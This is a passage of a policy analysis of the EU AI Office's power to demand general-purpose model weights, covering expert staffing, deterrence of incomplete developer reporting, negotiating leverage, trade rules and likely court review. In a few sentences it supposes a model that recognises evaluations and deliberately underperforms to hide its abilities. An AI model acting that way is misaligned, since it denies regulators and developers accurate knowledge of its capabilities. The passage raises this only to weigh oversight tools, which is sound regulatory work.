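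The panel is the quickest route. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets renewable two-year terms for its members. Each of the 27 member states, plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, should have between one and three members if suitable people apply, and at least four-fifths of members must come from these countries. That leaves at most 12 places on a full panel of 60 for people from elsewhere, including Americans and Britons, who staff many of the leading laboratories and the best-equipped testing institute. The panel also has to cover subjects such as fundamental rights and the use of AI in particular industries, so only some of its members will know how to analyse a model's internals.

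Panel members with the expertise to test a model may not be able to do so alone. They serve in a personal capacity and are not allowed to delegate their panel duties. A professor on the panel could design a good test and interpret the result, but would not bring the engineers needed to run it on a model with trillions of parameters. For a large test, the Commission would probably have to hire an organisation, and the regulation sets no nationality quota for those it finds through a call or procurement.

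The panel may be more useful for deciding when weights are worth examining. A simple majority of its members can send the Office a qualified alert about a model, and members may start preparing one on their own initiative. A member leading one of the panel's tasks can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, if a third of the panel supports the request. If a panel member is later appointed to evaluate a model, the Commission must check whether the appointment would compromise that person's current panel work and, if so, reassign it.

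The harder problem is finding people who are both qualified and independent. Few organisations have tested the most advanced models, and most of them learned how by working with the developers, often under contract. Evaluators who know a company's models well are therefore more likely to have been paid by that company. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office selected 20 organisations with relevant experience for a workshop in July 2026, and 19 took part, which gives a rough idea of the size of the field. In October the Office was still developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence.

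The workshop was about evaluators hired by developers, because the Act and its code of practice give outside evaluators a part in assessing systemic risks. This makes the shortage worse, because the Act lets the Commission hire these people but also gives developers a reason to hire them first, and developers can pay more. An evaluator that accepts a developer's contract has to explain that contract if the Commission wants to appoint it within the next 12 months, even for work on a rival's model.

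The Commission must consider an expert's past contracts, but they don't automatically disqualify the expert. A developer's objection can end an appointment only if it proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the criteria. The panel's own rules are stricter in one respect, since members may not work for or have a contract with a developer during their term if this could affect their independence. The Commission could therefore appoint a skilled evaluator who has worked for developers, but the developer under investigation would surely challenge the findings on that ground later. University researchers and groups that work mainly for governments would be safer choices, although fewer of them have handled a model of this size.

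The Office also cannot hire out everything. Its own staff must write the reasons for demanding access, choose a question that the weights could answer, and judge whether the experts' findings justify restricting a product. An office with nobody who understands the work could not tell whether a report it had paid for was any good, but the AI Office does have such staff. A single evaluation of one model's weights, with a narrow question and a hired team working on site, looks feasible now, but a regular programme covering every major developer does not.

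### Telling the two apart

The Commission's recruitment is evidence that it is holding the power in reserve, since an agency that wanted only a symbol would have little reason to advertise for specialists in interpretability and weight security. Whether it publishes a call for a standing list of experts will be more informative. Publishing one would take little effort and would not require a dispute with a developer, so if none appears by the end of 2027, the Commission's stated plans to hire experts will not seem very credible.

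A team preparing to examine closed models would also want to practise on open-weight ones such as Kimi K3. If the Office or its contractors published such work, that would be good evidence that the power is being held in reserve. Funding for secure computing or long on-site evaluations in the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028, would also be good evidence.

The wording of the first access decision will matter more than its date. A demand for the particular components that a test needs would suggest that officials knew what they wanted to find out, whereas a demand for everything on the regulation's list, announced at a press conference, would look like a political signal.

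If the Office doesn't use the power, that will be evidence of the power's purpose only once there has been a good reason to use it. For example, the scientific panel might warn that a model may be recognising API tests and hiding what it can do. If the Office then only asked for more documents, that would be strong evidence that the power is symbolic.

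## Whether the power deters false or incomplete reporting

The AI Office's right to demand a model's weights may make developers report more honestly, even if the Office never uses it. Most of what the Office knows about a closed model comes from the developer, which sometimes has a reason to leave something out. Suppose a developer runs ten tests of whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the model gives useful help in one. The developer can report all ten results and risk a delay to the launch, or it can leave that one out. The power deters incomplete reporting if the developer includes that result because officials might examine the model themselves.

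### Becker's model

In 1968, the economist Gary Becker published the standard account of why people break rules. In the version reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), they do so when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. Becker meant the model to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery, so it extends easily to companies.

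An offence brings a gain Y, which the offender keeps even if caught, and a chance p of being detected and fined f. The average result is Y − p × f, so someone indifferent to risk will offend if Y exceeds the expected penalty, p × f.

A 1% chance of a €1 billion fine deters an offender who is indifferent to risk as much as a 10% chance of a €100 million fine, because the expected fine is €10 million in both cases. But detection costs the state money, while a fine only moves money from one party to another. Becker concluded that the cheapest policy for such offenders is to catch very few of them and punish those few very heavily. This reasoning would appeal to a legislature that wanted to regulate AI without paying for many inspectors.

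Becker also noted that judges commonly believe certainty of punishment deters more than severity. In his model, this holds only for people who like risk, while those who dislike risk respond more to severity.

### An invented example

A hypothetical developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum fine of 3%, or €600 million. The probabilities in this example are invented. The Office has a 5% chance of discovering the missing test result from documents alone, and a 25% chance if it is capable of examining the model and does so. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the Office is capable.

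The documents alone produce an expected fine of 0.05 × €600 million, or €30 million. The access power adds:

0.1 × (0.25 − 0.05) × €600 million = €12 million

The addition shrinks in proportion to the developer's belief that the Office is capable:

| Developer's belief that the Office is capable | Overall chance of detection | Expected fine | Part due to the access power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | €150 million | €120 million |
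| 50% | 15% | €90 million | €60 million |
| 10% | 7% | €42 million | €12 million |
| 1% | 5.2% | €31.2 million | €1.2 million |
| 0% | 5% | €30 million | €0 |

A developer that is sure the Office can't examine its model therefore has no reason to fear the access power, although it still has to consider the €30 million. If a fifth of its turnover came from the EU, €12 million would be little more than one day's sales there, which is small compared with a month's delay. Legislators could have added the same €12 million by raising the maximum fine from 3% to 4.2% of turnover, without creating a power to examine models.

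The calculation assumes that the Commission would impose the maximum fine and that a capable Office would examine every model. If it examined only one in three, the €12 million would fall to €4 million. But a developer caught hiding a dangerous result might also lose customers and investors, or have to withdraw the model. If the developer valued those losses at €3 billion, the access power would add €72 million.

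The example overstates how much the power to demand weights deters false reporting, because weights contain no record of which tests a developer ran. Officials who studied the weights might learn that the model can help make a weapon. But a fine also requires intent or negligence, and the evidence for that is in test logs and emails.

The Office could most easily discover the missing result by running a similar test through an API, much as researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars' exhaust on the road. Suppose the developer is 80% sure that the Office can do this, and that a repeat test would raise the chance of detection by ten percentage points. The expected fine then rises by €48 million, four times the increase in the original example. A modest check that the Office can clearly perform may therefore deter more than a deep examination that it probably can't. Access to the weights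 would matter most if the model detected tests and performed below its ability on them, but the Office is also least skilled at investigating this.

Stronger deterrence could also backfire, because a developer afraid of being caught with an unreported result may not run the test, so that there is nothing to report. The Commission could call this negligent but would struggle to prove it unless the Act or its code of practice clearly called for the test.

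### Doubt about what the Office can do

Defenders of the power can reply that a developer can't safely judge the Office by its headcount. The Office can hire outside experts, and it can have logging switched off, so the developer may never learn how good an examination was. The developer's lawyers also have more to lose from a scandal than to gain from a slightly earlier launch, so they will probably advise caution. In Becker's terms, they dislike risk and give a large fine extra weight.

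The 10% already includes the developer's doubt, so that doubt does not automatically add to the €12 million. If the developer is indifferent to risk, doubt strengthens deterrence only if it leads the developer to overestimate the Office.

Some evidence suggests that firms react to inspectors without calculating the odds. In *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2023) worked with Uruguay's tax authority to send letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. Letters about audits reduced evasion, but the firms did not respond as if they were weighing the chance of an audit and the size of the penalty. The researchers attribute this to fear, which led firms to neglect the odds. If AI developers behaved the same way, merely mentioning weights in the implementing regulation might have some effect. I doubt it would last, because a large developer has specialists who follow the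 Office's hiring and often know the people it hires.

### Employees who know the truth

The person who ran the tenth test may tell the Office about it. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Engineers also change employers often, so the developer would have to rely on the silence of people who may soon work for a rival.

Reports from employees could matter more than the Office's own skills. A 10% chance that an employee reports an omission would raise the expected penalty by €57 million, if the report always led to a fine. But most of that deterrence would exist without the access power, because an official who knows that a particular test took place can ask for its results under Article 91.

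If the developer denies that the test took place, or has destroyed the records, the Office could use the access power to try the same questions on the model. An informant can tell a small team what to look for, so that it does not have to search for every possible danger. An API would usually be enough, unless the informant alleged something about the model's internals or about a version that the developer no longer runs.

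### An abler agency later

The developer also has to consider what the Office will be able to do in several years. Under the time limits in the European Commission's implementing regulation, a misleading answer sent in September 2026 could lead to a fine until September 2031, or until September 2036 if the Office restarted the period in time. A request for more information or an invitation to a structured dialogue would restart it.

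The period could last even longer if the omission counts as continuing conduct, because the five years would then begin only when the conduct stops. Developers must keep their technical documentation up to date, so the Commission could argue that a developer that omits a result keeps breaking the rules until it corrects the file. The regulation does not settle whether that argument would succeed.

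The best reply to the objection that the Office lacks capacity now is that it may gain capacity later. A developer might see a 10% chance that the Office is capable today but a 50% chance that it will be within ten years. The access power would add €60 million to the expected fine instead of €12 million. A distant fine worries managers less, and if they discount the future at 10% a year, €60 million in ten years is worth about €23 million now. However, the cap in the European Commission's text of Article 101 depends on turnover in the "preceding financial year", which probably means the year before the decision. If a developer's turnover grew by more than 10% a year, the growth in the maximum fine would outweigh the discount.

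But a future agency can examine an old model only if somebody has kept it. The implementing regulation does not require anyone to preserve old weights. The Act requires a foreign developer's EU representative to keep the technical documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market, but that documentation does not include the weights. A developer that deleted a model before anyone asked for access could say it no longer had the model. Punishing the deletion itself would be hard, since developers retire models for ordinary commercial reasons.

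Many developers will keep old weights anyway, because storage is cheap and old models are useful in research. In 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models. Copies of an open-weight model will survive even if its developer deletes its own. But developers with the most to hide also have the most reason to delete their weights, so without a duty to preserve them, the threat of a later examination deters those developers least. If the weights had been deleted, the later agency would have to rely on documents and former employees.

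### What studies of inspection have found

Nobody has measured how the access power affects AI developers. Research on other industries mostly compares different kinds of inspection, probably because a regulator can inspect firms at random but can't fairly fine them at random.

The study closest to a developer's choice of what to report is *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle 2012). Telle helped Norway's environmental agency run an experiment on about 2,000 firms that imported goods from Asia, some likely to contain hazardous substances. The agency carried out 534 audits between 2007 and 2010, and randomly chose whether an official would visit the firm and fill in the audit form or the firm would fill in the same form and post it. Officials found violations at 54% of the firms they visited, but only 30% of the forms that firms filled in themselves revealed any.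 Some firms may not have known the rules, but the difference suggests that companies leave out a lot when they report on themselves.

The Norwegian agency had also sent some firms, again chosen at random, a letter saying that it would audit more often and might report serious violations to the police. When it audited firms a few months later, those that had received the letter complied no better than the others. Actual audits did make a difference, with 26% of firms audited the year before in violation, compared with 41% of those that had not been audited. Telle attributes the letter's failure to the fact that the agency answered most first violations with a warning. An access power that the Office has announced but not used is more like the letter than the audit.

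Accounting offers better evidence on the effect of an unused power. The United States inspects the auditors of companies listed on its stock exchanges, including foreign auditors, but some foreign governments have refused to let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors the inspectors could reach with those they could not. Auditors within reach more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The two groups showed no observable difference before the inspections began. Access itself may therefore have made auditors more candid, but the American regulator was already inspecting firms and knew how to read an audit file.

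In *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) used data on companies from 55 countries to separate the effect of inspections from the effect of the threat of inspection. An auditor's first inspection improved its work beyond any effect of the threat. This fits the Norwegian finding, although the accounting studies weren't randomised.

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. For half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. An independent team also repeated a random 20% of these auditors' readings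 without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants cut their pollution. The researchers introduced these changes together, so the effect of the repeat measurements alone is unknown. But those measurements required only a second reading of the same pollutants at the same place, which is closer to rerunning a developer's test through an API than to studying the model's weights.

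More inspections do not always improve compliance much. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports an experiment in Gujarat that roughly doubled the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants but raised compliance only slightly. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 481 plants received the extra visits and 479 served for comparison. When inspectors chose which plants to visit, they went to those they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year and to half of all plants less than once a year. The researchers' model suggests that these visits reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. For the Office, a good tip about one model may be more useful than sparse inspections of every model.

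Few of these studies bear directly on the size of the penalty. Earnhart and Friesen (2023), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, used data on wastewater from American chemical plants. Increasing the likelihood or severity of punishment reduced pollution where both were already high, and increasing the likelihood worked better. Where both were low, increasing either was counterproductive. The AI Act has a high maximum fine but probably a low chance of detection, so neither result quite applies.

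Research on workplace safety also provides stronger evidence for imposing penalties than for threatening them. ISHN, a trade magazine, summarises a review that found strong evidence that citations and penalties reduce injuries, but only limited to mixed evidence that the threat of them does. According to Smith, the review also found that inspections without penalties do not reduce injuries. This conflicts with the Norwegian experiment, where audits improved compliance even though they usually led only to warnings.

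Wider reviews give little reason to be confident about any single measure. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) examined 106 studies and found that laws had a small deterrent effect on companies, while inspections and other regulatory policies had mixed effects. It rated the evidence as generally poor. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) analysed 58 studies and found that regulatory policy was the only type of measure that significantly deterred companies on its own, though inconsistently, and that combinations of measures worked more reliably.

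On this evidence, I expect the unused power over weights to deter a little at most, and much less than a few repeat tests would. But the Office might need to examine only a few models to change that. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, found that one additional fine for water pollution cut violations across an American state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other plants responded almost as strongly as the fined plant, apparently because they now took the regulator more seriously. There are few leading AI developers and they watch each other closely, so one competent examination that exposed a false report could raise the 10% in the example for all of them. An examination that visibly failed would lower it, making the power a weaker deterrent than if the Office had never used it.

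## Whether the power gives the regulator leverage in negotiation

A developer might fear a demand for its weights even if it were certain that nobody at the AI Office could interpret them or would ever run the model. The Office's copy would give thieves a second place to steal the model from. The developer's engineers would have to spend time preparing the transfer, and other governments might then ask for copies of their own.

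The Office could therefore offer not to demand the weights in return for something it can use. It might ask for a version of the model without safeguards, complete logs of the developer's tests, or more time for outside testing before release. On this account, the Office's leverage depends on how much the developer would lose by handing over its weights, and hardly at all on how much the Office would learn from them. A capacity gap would then matter much less than it does for deterrence.

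### Bargaining in the shadow of the law

The best-known account of how legal powers shape private deals comes from research on divorce. Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, cited estimates that American couples probably contested fewer than 10% of divorces in court. The rest settled, but what a judge would have ordered still influenced the terms. Suppose the law gave every mother custody and every father two weekends a month. A father who wanted more time would have to offer something in return, such as money, and neither parent would accept a deal worse than the judge's order. The law therefore gives each parent "bargaining chips", even if they never go to court.

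The access power may give the Office a similar bargaining chip. If talks fail, the Commission can demand access, and the developer must then comply, challenge the demand in court or risk a fine. The developer would accept any deal that cost it less than the cheapest of these options, which limits what the Office can win. The hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. If handing over its weights would cost it €2 billion, it would rather pay the fine, so it would make concessions worth €600 million at most. It would offer more only if it also expected further fines or restrictions on selling the model. The lack of a set daily penalty in Article 101 therefore weakens the Office's position in talks as well as in court.

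Mnookin and Kornhauser also wrote that uncertainty and the cost of a dispute affect a settlement. Uncertainty may help the Office, because the Act is unclear about whether the Commission can insist on a copy of the weights, and a developer that dislikes risk might concede something to avoid finding out. The cost of a dispute favours the developer, which can hire more lawyers, while a long case would take up much of the time of a unit of about 40 people.

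### Where the Act allows a deal

Most bargaining will probably happen before any formal demand. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the AI Office's first tool of choice. The Office has held these talks since 2025 and may use its formal powers where the talks are not sufficient.

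Before it requests access to a model, the European Commission can open a structured dialogue with the developer to ask about its internal testing, its safeguards against systemic risk and its other precautions. A developer that answered fully would give the Commission less reason to demand access to the model.

Under Article 93(3) of the Act, a developer's commitments can become binding in the dialogue before corrective measures, if they address a systemic risk, but not in the dialogue before an access request. Suppose a developer promised better test logs to avoid a demand for its weights, and then sent poor ones. The Office could formally request the logs or go back to demanding access, but it could not enforce the promise. To get an enforceable promise, it would have to open a dialogue about corrective measures and treat the promise as a way of reducing a systemic risk. Outside testing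 before release would probably qualify, but better record-keeping might not.

A binding commitment only partly protects the developer. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, officials may reopen closed proceedings if the measures prove ineffective or the model's systemic risks change significantly, even if the developer has kept its commitment. Those risks could change whenever users found a new way to misuse the model. The deal also has a weakness for the Office, because Article 101 does not expressly list breaking a binding commitment among the grounds for a fine. The Commission would have to argue that the breach falls under one of the listed grounds.

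Christoph warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, developers will conclude that the Office wants to avoid confrontation. But the Commission already uses the prospect of scrutiny as an incentive. According to Christoph, its guidelines promise more trust to developers that sign the code of practice, while others can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. Developers have no reason to doubt that the Office would send an extra request, since doing so takes the Office little effort, but they have more reason to doubt that it would demand their weights.

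### A threat that would hurt the regulator

The main objection to the leverage argument is that the Office would probably prefer not to hold the weights. It could learn little from them, and a leak would embarrass the Commission as well as harm the developer. The developer knows this, so it may refuse and wait for the Office to give up.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a threat to do something that would also hurt the person making it achieves nothing unless he can show that he would have a reason to carry it out. A shop that threatens to cut its prices if a competitor does so is only announcing what it would do anyway, but a union that threatens to strike over a few cents an hour is in a harder position because striking would hurt its own members too.

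A threat can be credible even if carrying it out would hurt the person making it more than the target. Schelling's example is a driver who threatens to smash an old car with a new one, which may work if the other driver believes it. For its threat to be credible, the Office only has to prefer taking the weights to backing down after a refusal, even if it would lose more than the developer and gain nothing from having them.

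### An invented negotiation

Suppose that giving the Office custody of the weights would cost the developer 100, in units that could be millions of euros. Custody would cost the Office 20, including the risk of a leak, and what it learned would be worth 5. Carrying out the threat would therefore leave the Office worse off:

5 − 20 = −15

The Office would lose nothing by backing down, so it would back down if the developer refused. The developer can predict this, so it refuses and the Office gains nothing. The developer's potential loss of 100 doesn't affect its decision, because it doesn't expect to incur that loss.

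Now suppose that carrying out the threat would also preserve a reputation for firmness worth 20 to the Office, because developers would take its later demands seriously. The Office would gain 5 by going ahead:

5 + 20 − 20 = 5

If the Office gains as much from each concession as the developer loses, any concession worth between 5 and 100 would leave both sides better off than custody would. If they split the benefit equally, they settle at the midpoint, 52.5.

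On-site access would cost the developer less, say 30, because no copy of the weights would leave its computers. The Office would learn just as much, at a cost of only 2. It would gain 3 by carrying out a threat to demand this access, so the developer would believe the threat even if the Office had no reputation to protect. If the two sides split the difference between 3 and 30 equally, the Office gets a concession worth 16.5.

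| Threat | Cost to the developer | Office's net gain from carrying it out | Concession the Office wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody, with no reputation at stake | 100 | −15 | 0 |
| Custody, with a reputation worth 20 | 100 | 5 | 52.5 |
| On-site access, with no reputation at stake | 30 | 3 | 16.5 |

Reducing the risk of a leak makes the threat of access more credible but weaker, because access would then do less harm to both sides. Taking custody of a copy of the weights is a stronger threat than on-site access only if the developer thinks it is likely enough to happen. If a developer would lose 100 from handing over a copy and 30 from on-site access, a 30% chance of having to hand over a copy would carry the same expected loss as certain on-site access.

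Poor security at the Office would have the opposite effect, making custody more frightening for the developer but also worse for the Office. Schelling imagined a man who knocks at a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. Schelling thought the man would be more likely to get the money if his eyes were bloodshot. An Office that seemed reckless enough to take weights it couldn't protect might likewise frighten developers into conceding more, but its recklessness would also help them challenge the demand in court.

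The example also shows that the leverage argument needs correcting, because what the Office can learn from the weights can determine whether its threat is credible. If the Office became skilled enough to learn something worth 25 from them, it would gain 5 from custody even with no reputation at stake, and could win the same 52.5. Once the threat is credible, most of the concession's value comes from the developer's potential loss.

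The equal split is only a convenient assumption. Economists derive it from a formula, the Nash bargaining solution. *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics* (Wickelgren, 2004) criticises the use of that formula in legal scholarship. A patient developer might hold the Office to little more than 5, while an anxious one might concede much more than half. The figure of 52.5 also assumes that the Office can preserve its reputation only by carrying out the threat. If a good settlement would preserve it equally well, the Office would have more reason to settle, and an equal split would give it 42.5.

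### How the Office could make the threat credible

Reputation is the most obvious way to make a threat credible. Schelling noted that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver, because it has to think about its reputation in later accidents. The Office is in a similar position because it will deal with the same few developers for years, and they would remember if it backed down once.

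But Schelling also pointed out that people can stake their reputation publicly only if others can see both what they demanded and what they accepted. The compliance dialogues are private, so other developers may never learn whether the Office gave in or stood firm. This weakens the threat but doesn't remove it, because the developer in the dialogue would know, and Schelling argued that a negotiator can also stake its reputation with the party it is threatening.

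Legislators can also make a threat credible by taking away the regulator's freedom to retreat. Schelling observed that American negotiators could hold a firmer line when Congress had fixed their position by law, and that "freedom may be freedom to capitulate". Article 92 leaves the Commission free to decide whether to demand access. According to Agence Europe, the member states' first draft in the Digital Omnibus negotiations required the Office to open proceedings under its separate powers whenever it had a reasonable suspicion, but their second draft only allowed it to. A duty would have made the threat of an investigation more credible, but it could also have forced a small office to open cases that it didn't have the staff to finish.

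Another of Schelling's methods for making a threat credible is to give the decision to an agent who wouldn't suffer from carrying it out. The AI Office is poorly suited to this role because it is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade agreements and promotes European industry. A developer may reasonably expect other commissioners to object to a confrontation. An independent agency with only one task would more easily convince developers that it would carry out its threats.

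The developer also has to believe that cooperating will spare it from a demand for its weights. If it sees a 40% chance that the Office will demand custody next year regardless of what the developer does now, making a concession removes only 60 of its potential loss of 100. A regulator that seems likely to demand weights from everyone therefore has less leverage than one that would demand them only from developers that obstruct it. The Office could increase its leverage by publishing the circumstances in which it would ask for weights and by leaving cooperative developers alone.

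### Starting with smaller threats

In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed combining firmness and restraint in an enforcement pyramid. Most of the regulator's work takes place at the base, through persuasion. The levels above are warning letters, then civil and criminal penalties, and finally the loss of the firm's licence. The regulator moves up a level when a firm refuses to cooperate and eases off when it complies.

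Braithwaite introduced the intermediate levels because a single drastic sanction makes a poor threat. Some agencies can do little except withdraw a licence. Taking a television station off the air is politically impossible except after an extraordinary offence, so the station has little reason to fear losing its licence. Braithwaite and the economist Ian Ayres made the pyramid famous in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, which observed that American regulation was often ineffective despite being more adversarial in tone than regulation elsewhere.

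The access power can form its own pyramid of escalating demands, because the implementing regulation lets the Commission choose among several forms of access. The Office could start with an API, move on to an unrestricted version of the model and then to on-site examination of the weights, and ask for a copy only if all of these failed. Because each step would add little to the last, the threat to take it would be more credible than a threat to demand a copy immediately. A developer that obstructed an on-site examination would also give the Office a new reason to seek a copy.

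A regulator's strongest power may affect its milder dealings with companies even if the power is never used. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and colleagues identified a group of agencies that never or hardly ever used their enormous powers. Braithwaite called them "Benign Big Guns". The Reserve Bank could take over banks, and the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal could close a station. Yet a lawyer for a consumer group described the tribunal's approach as "regulation by raised eyebrows". The data couldn't show how well these agencies achieved their goals, and Braithwaite left open how far a regulator could rely on bluff to appear this powerful.

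The comparison is also limited because the tribunal needed no unusual technical skill to revoke a licence, whereas the AI Office would need a lot of skill to make use of a copy of the weights. The AI Act's closest equivalent to revoking a licence is the power to restrict or withdraw a model under Article 93. The Office could carry out that threat without being able to interpret the weights, if it had enough other evidence to defend its decision. Most developers would probably also fear losing the European market more than an inspection. The Office's leverage may therefore come mainly from its power over sales, with the access power as an intermediate step.

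Regulators have found gradual escalation hard to practise. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that the enforcement pyramid appeals to officials partly because it supports the professional autonomy they want. The AI Office would have particular trouble escalating slowly, because a dispute over one model could outlast the model's time on the market, and the developer could offer each concession just before the next deadline. The Office would need to set short deadlines and keep to them.

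### What developers can threaten in return

A developer can delay releasing a model in the EU or leave out some of its features, which would give European companies that wanted the new model a reason to complain to the Commission. In 2024 Meta withheld multimodal versions of its Llama models from the EU, and Apple delayed AI features there, both citing European regulation.

This threat has to be credible too. If the hypothetical developer made a fifth of its €20 billion turnover in the EU, leaving would cost it about €330 million in sales a month, and competitors would take its customers. It would lose much less by delaying a new model for a month while the old one stayed on sale, so the Commission should take a threat of delay more seriously than a threat to leave. A developer can also keep officials waiting for early access, as the Office found with Anthropic's Mythos. But if Andrš is right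 that the Act can cover models that developers never release to the public, keeping a model off the European market may not exempt it from the Office's powers.

Developers can also ask their governments for help. According to CFG, American negotiators described the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act as "non-tariff barriers" during trade talks with the EU. The EU said its digital rules were not up for negotiation, which the United States disputed. Schelling had described this defence in an example about tariffs on cheese and cars, in which a side threatened with an unrelated tariff increase can protect itself by sending negotiators who have no authority to discuss it. The EU's defence works only as long as its leaders refuse to link digital rules to trade. Before these talks, the Commission had delayed sustainability rules after similar American pressure, so Washington had some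 reason to doubt that refusal.

Pressure also came from inside Europe. CFG reports that, before the duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, about 50 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. More than 40 experts, along with the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton, urged the Commission to refuse, and 52 civil society organisations also opposed a pause. The Commission kept the August date but later proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. Wilson Sonsini notes that the Omnibus postponed those rules without affecting the powers over general-purpose models. Political pressure has changed the AI Act, but it did not stop the access power from taking effect. Pressure not to use the power is harder to resist, though, because the Commission can hold back without the public vote that a postponement requires.

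### Source code in trade agreements

Some trade agreements bar governments from demanding foreign companies' source code, to stop countries from making companies hand over technology in return for permission to sell. The EU has accepted such a rule in its digital trade agreement with Singapore, in force since 1 February 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU-Singapore digital trade pact aims to curb data localisation demands* reports that the agreement bans forced transfers of software source code.

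The EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement bars each side from requiring access to source code as a condition of entering its market, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia. The agreement still lets regulators, police and courts require changes to software so that it complies with local law. But BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, warns in *Key points on EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement* (2025) that the wording may limit regulators' ability to enforce laws such as the AI Act. It fears that the wording could obstruct investigations into fraud and security flaws.

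The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) also has a source code rule that restricts regulators. They may demand the code only for a specific investigation or proceeding, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen objects in its *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025) that officials may be unable to justify an investigation until they have seen the code, and so may have to wait until someone suffers harm.

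Article 92 would probably fit within an exception like the USMCA's, since the Commission must open an evaluation of a particular model and give its reasons before demanding access. The Commission can also gather grounds for suspicion from documents and API tests, which partly answers Public Citizen's objection. A developer could argue that access is a condition of selling in Europe, because refusing it can lead to fines and perhaps a ban. The Commission would reply that it asks only after opening an evaluation, and does not require every developer to hand over code before selling there.

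These treaties offer the leading developers little direct protection. The EU is not a party to the USMCA, and it appears to have no comparable agreement with the United States or China, where most of these developers are based. A rule that protects only source code may also not cover model weights, so a demand for source code, which is named in Article 92, may be easier to challenge under a trade agreement than a demand for weights, which the Commission added in its implementing regulation.

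Trade commitments have still influenced the AI Act indirectly. The press report *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI’s source codes* describes internal Commission documents that Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, obtained through a freedom of information request. The documents show that the Commission's trade department sent its digital department several requests about the draft Act. Because of a digital trade agreement, the draft gave public authorities and outside auditors less access to source code. Developers' interests thus shaped the power before any developer had to negotiate with the AI Office.

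Future trade agreements may mention model weights explicitly. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* lists a side letter on source code and model weights among the possible results of the agreement's current review, although no government has published such a proposal. The technology industry already uses earlier agreements as precedents. CCIA's *Comments on USMCA Review* (2025), from a technology trade association, cites the spread of limits on source-code demands and other digital trade rules as evidence of a growing consensus. If the United States, Mexico and Canada agreed to protect weights, American negotiators could ask the EU to accept the same rule, and developers would have a stronger argument for refusing to give their weights to the AI Office.

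## Whether a court would uphold a demand the agency cannot use

A developer that expects to win in court has little reason to make concessions. In the invented negotiation, a credible threat to take custody of the weights won the Office a concession worth 52.5. If both sides see only a 40% chance that a court would uphold the demand, and the Office loses nothing by trying, the concession falls to 40% of that, or 21. If defeat would also cost the Office 10 in lost reputation, it can expect to lose by going ahead:

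(0.4 × 5) − (0.6 × 10) = −4

The threat then stops being credible, and the developer can safely refuse.

No demand for access under Article 92 has become public, so there is probably no judgment on the article yet. The best guide is a series of cases about the Commission's information requests to companies under competition law. The General Court hears these cases first, and the Court of Justice hears appeals on points of law.

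### What the Commission would have to show

| Requirement | Source | Difficulty for an office that cannot analyse weights |
|---|---|---|
| State the purpose and reasons | Article 92(4) of the AI Act | It must explain what it hopes to learn from the weights |
| Request only strictly necessary data | Article 78(2) of the AI Act | Tests through an API might answer the same question |
| Seek access "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" | Article 2 of the implementing regulation | Weights that nobody can study may not serve any objective |
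| Act proportionately | General principle of EU law | The risk of a leak may outweigh the benefit |

Article 78 also requires authorities to protect the data they obtain with adequate cybersecurity and to delete it once they no longer need it. The European Commission applies the same requirements to the experts it hires. An authority without secure storage could therefore break the Act by taking a copy of the weights, even if it had a good use for them.

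In *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (2023), the General Court of the European Union set out the usual proportionality test. A measure must be capable of achieving a legitimate aim. If several measures would achieve it, the authority must choose the least onerous. The measure's disadvantages must also not be disproportionate to the aim.

The AI Act looks slightly stricter than competition law. Competition law lets the Commission demand "all necessary information" and requires it to state a purpose, but doesn't separately mention reasons. The difference may be small in practice because the EU treaties require reasons for every such decision.

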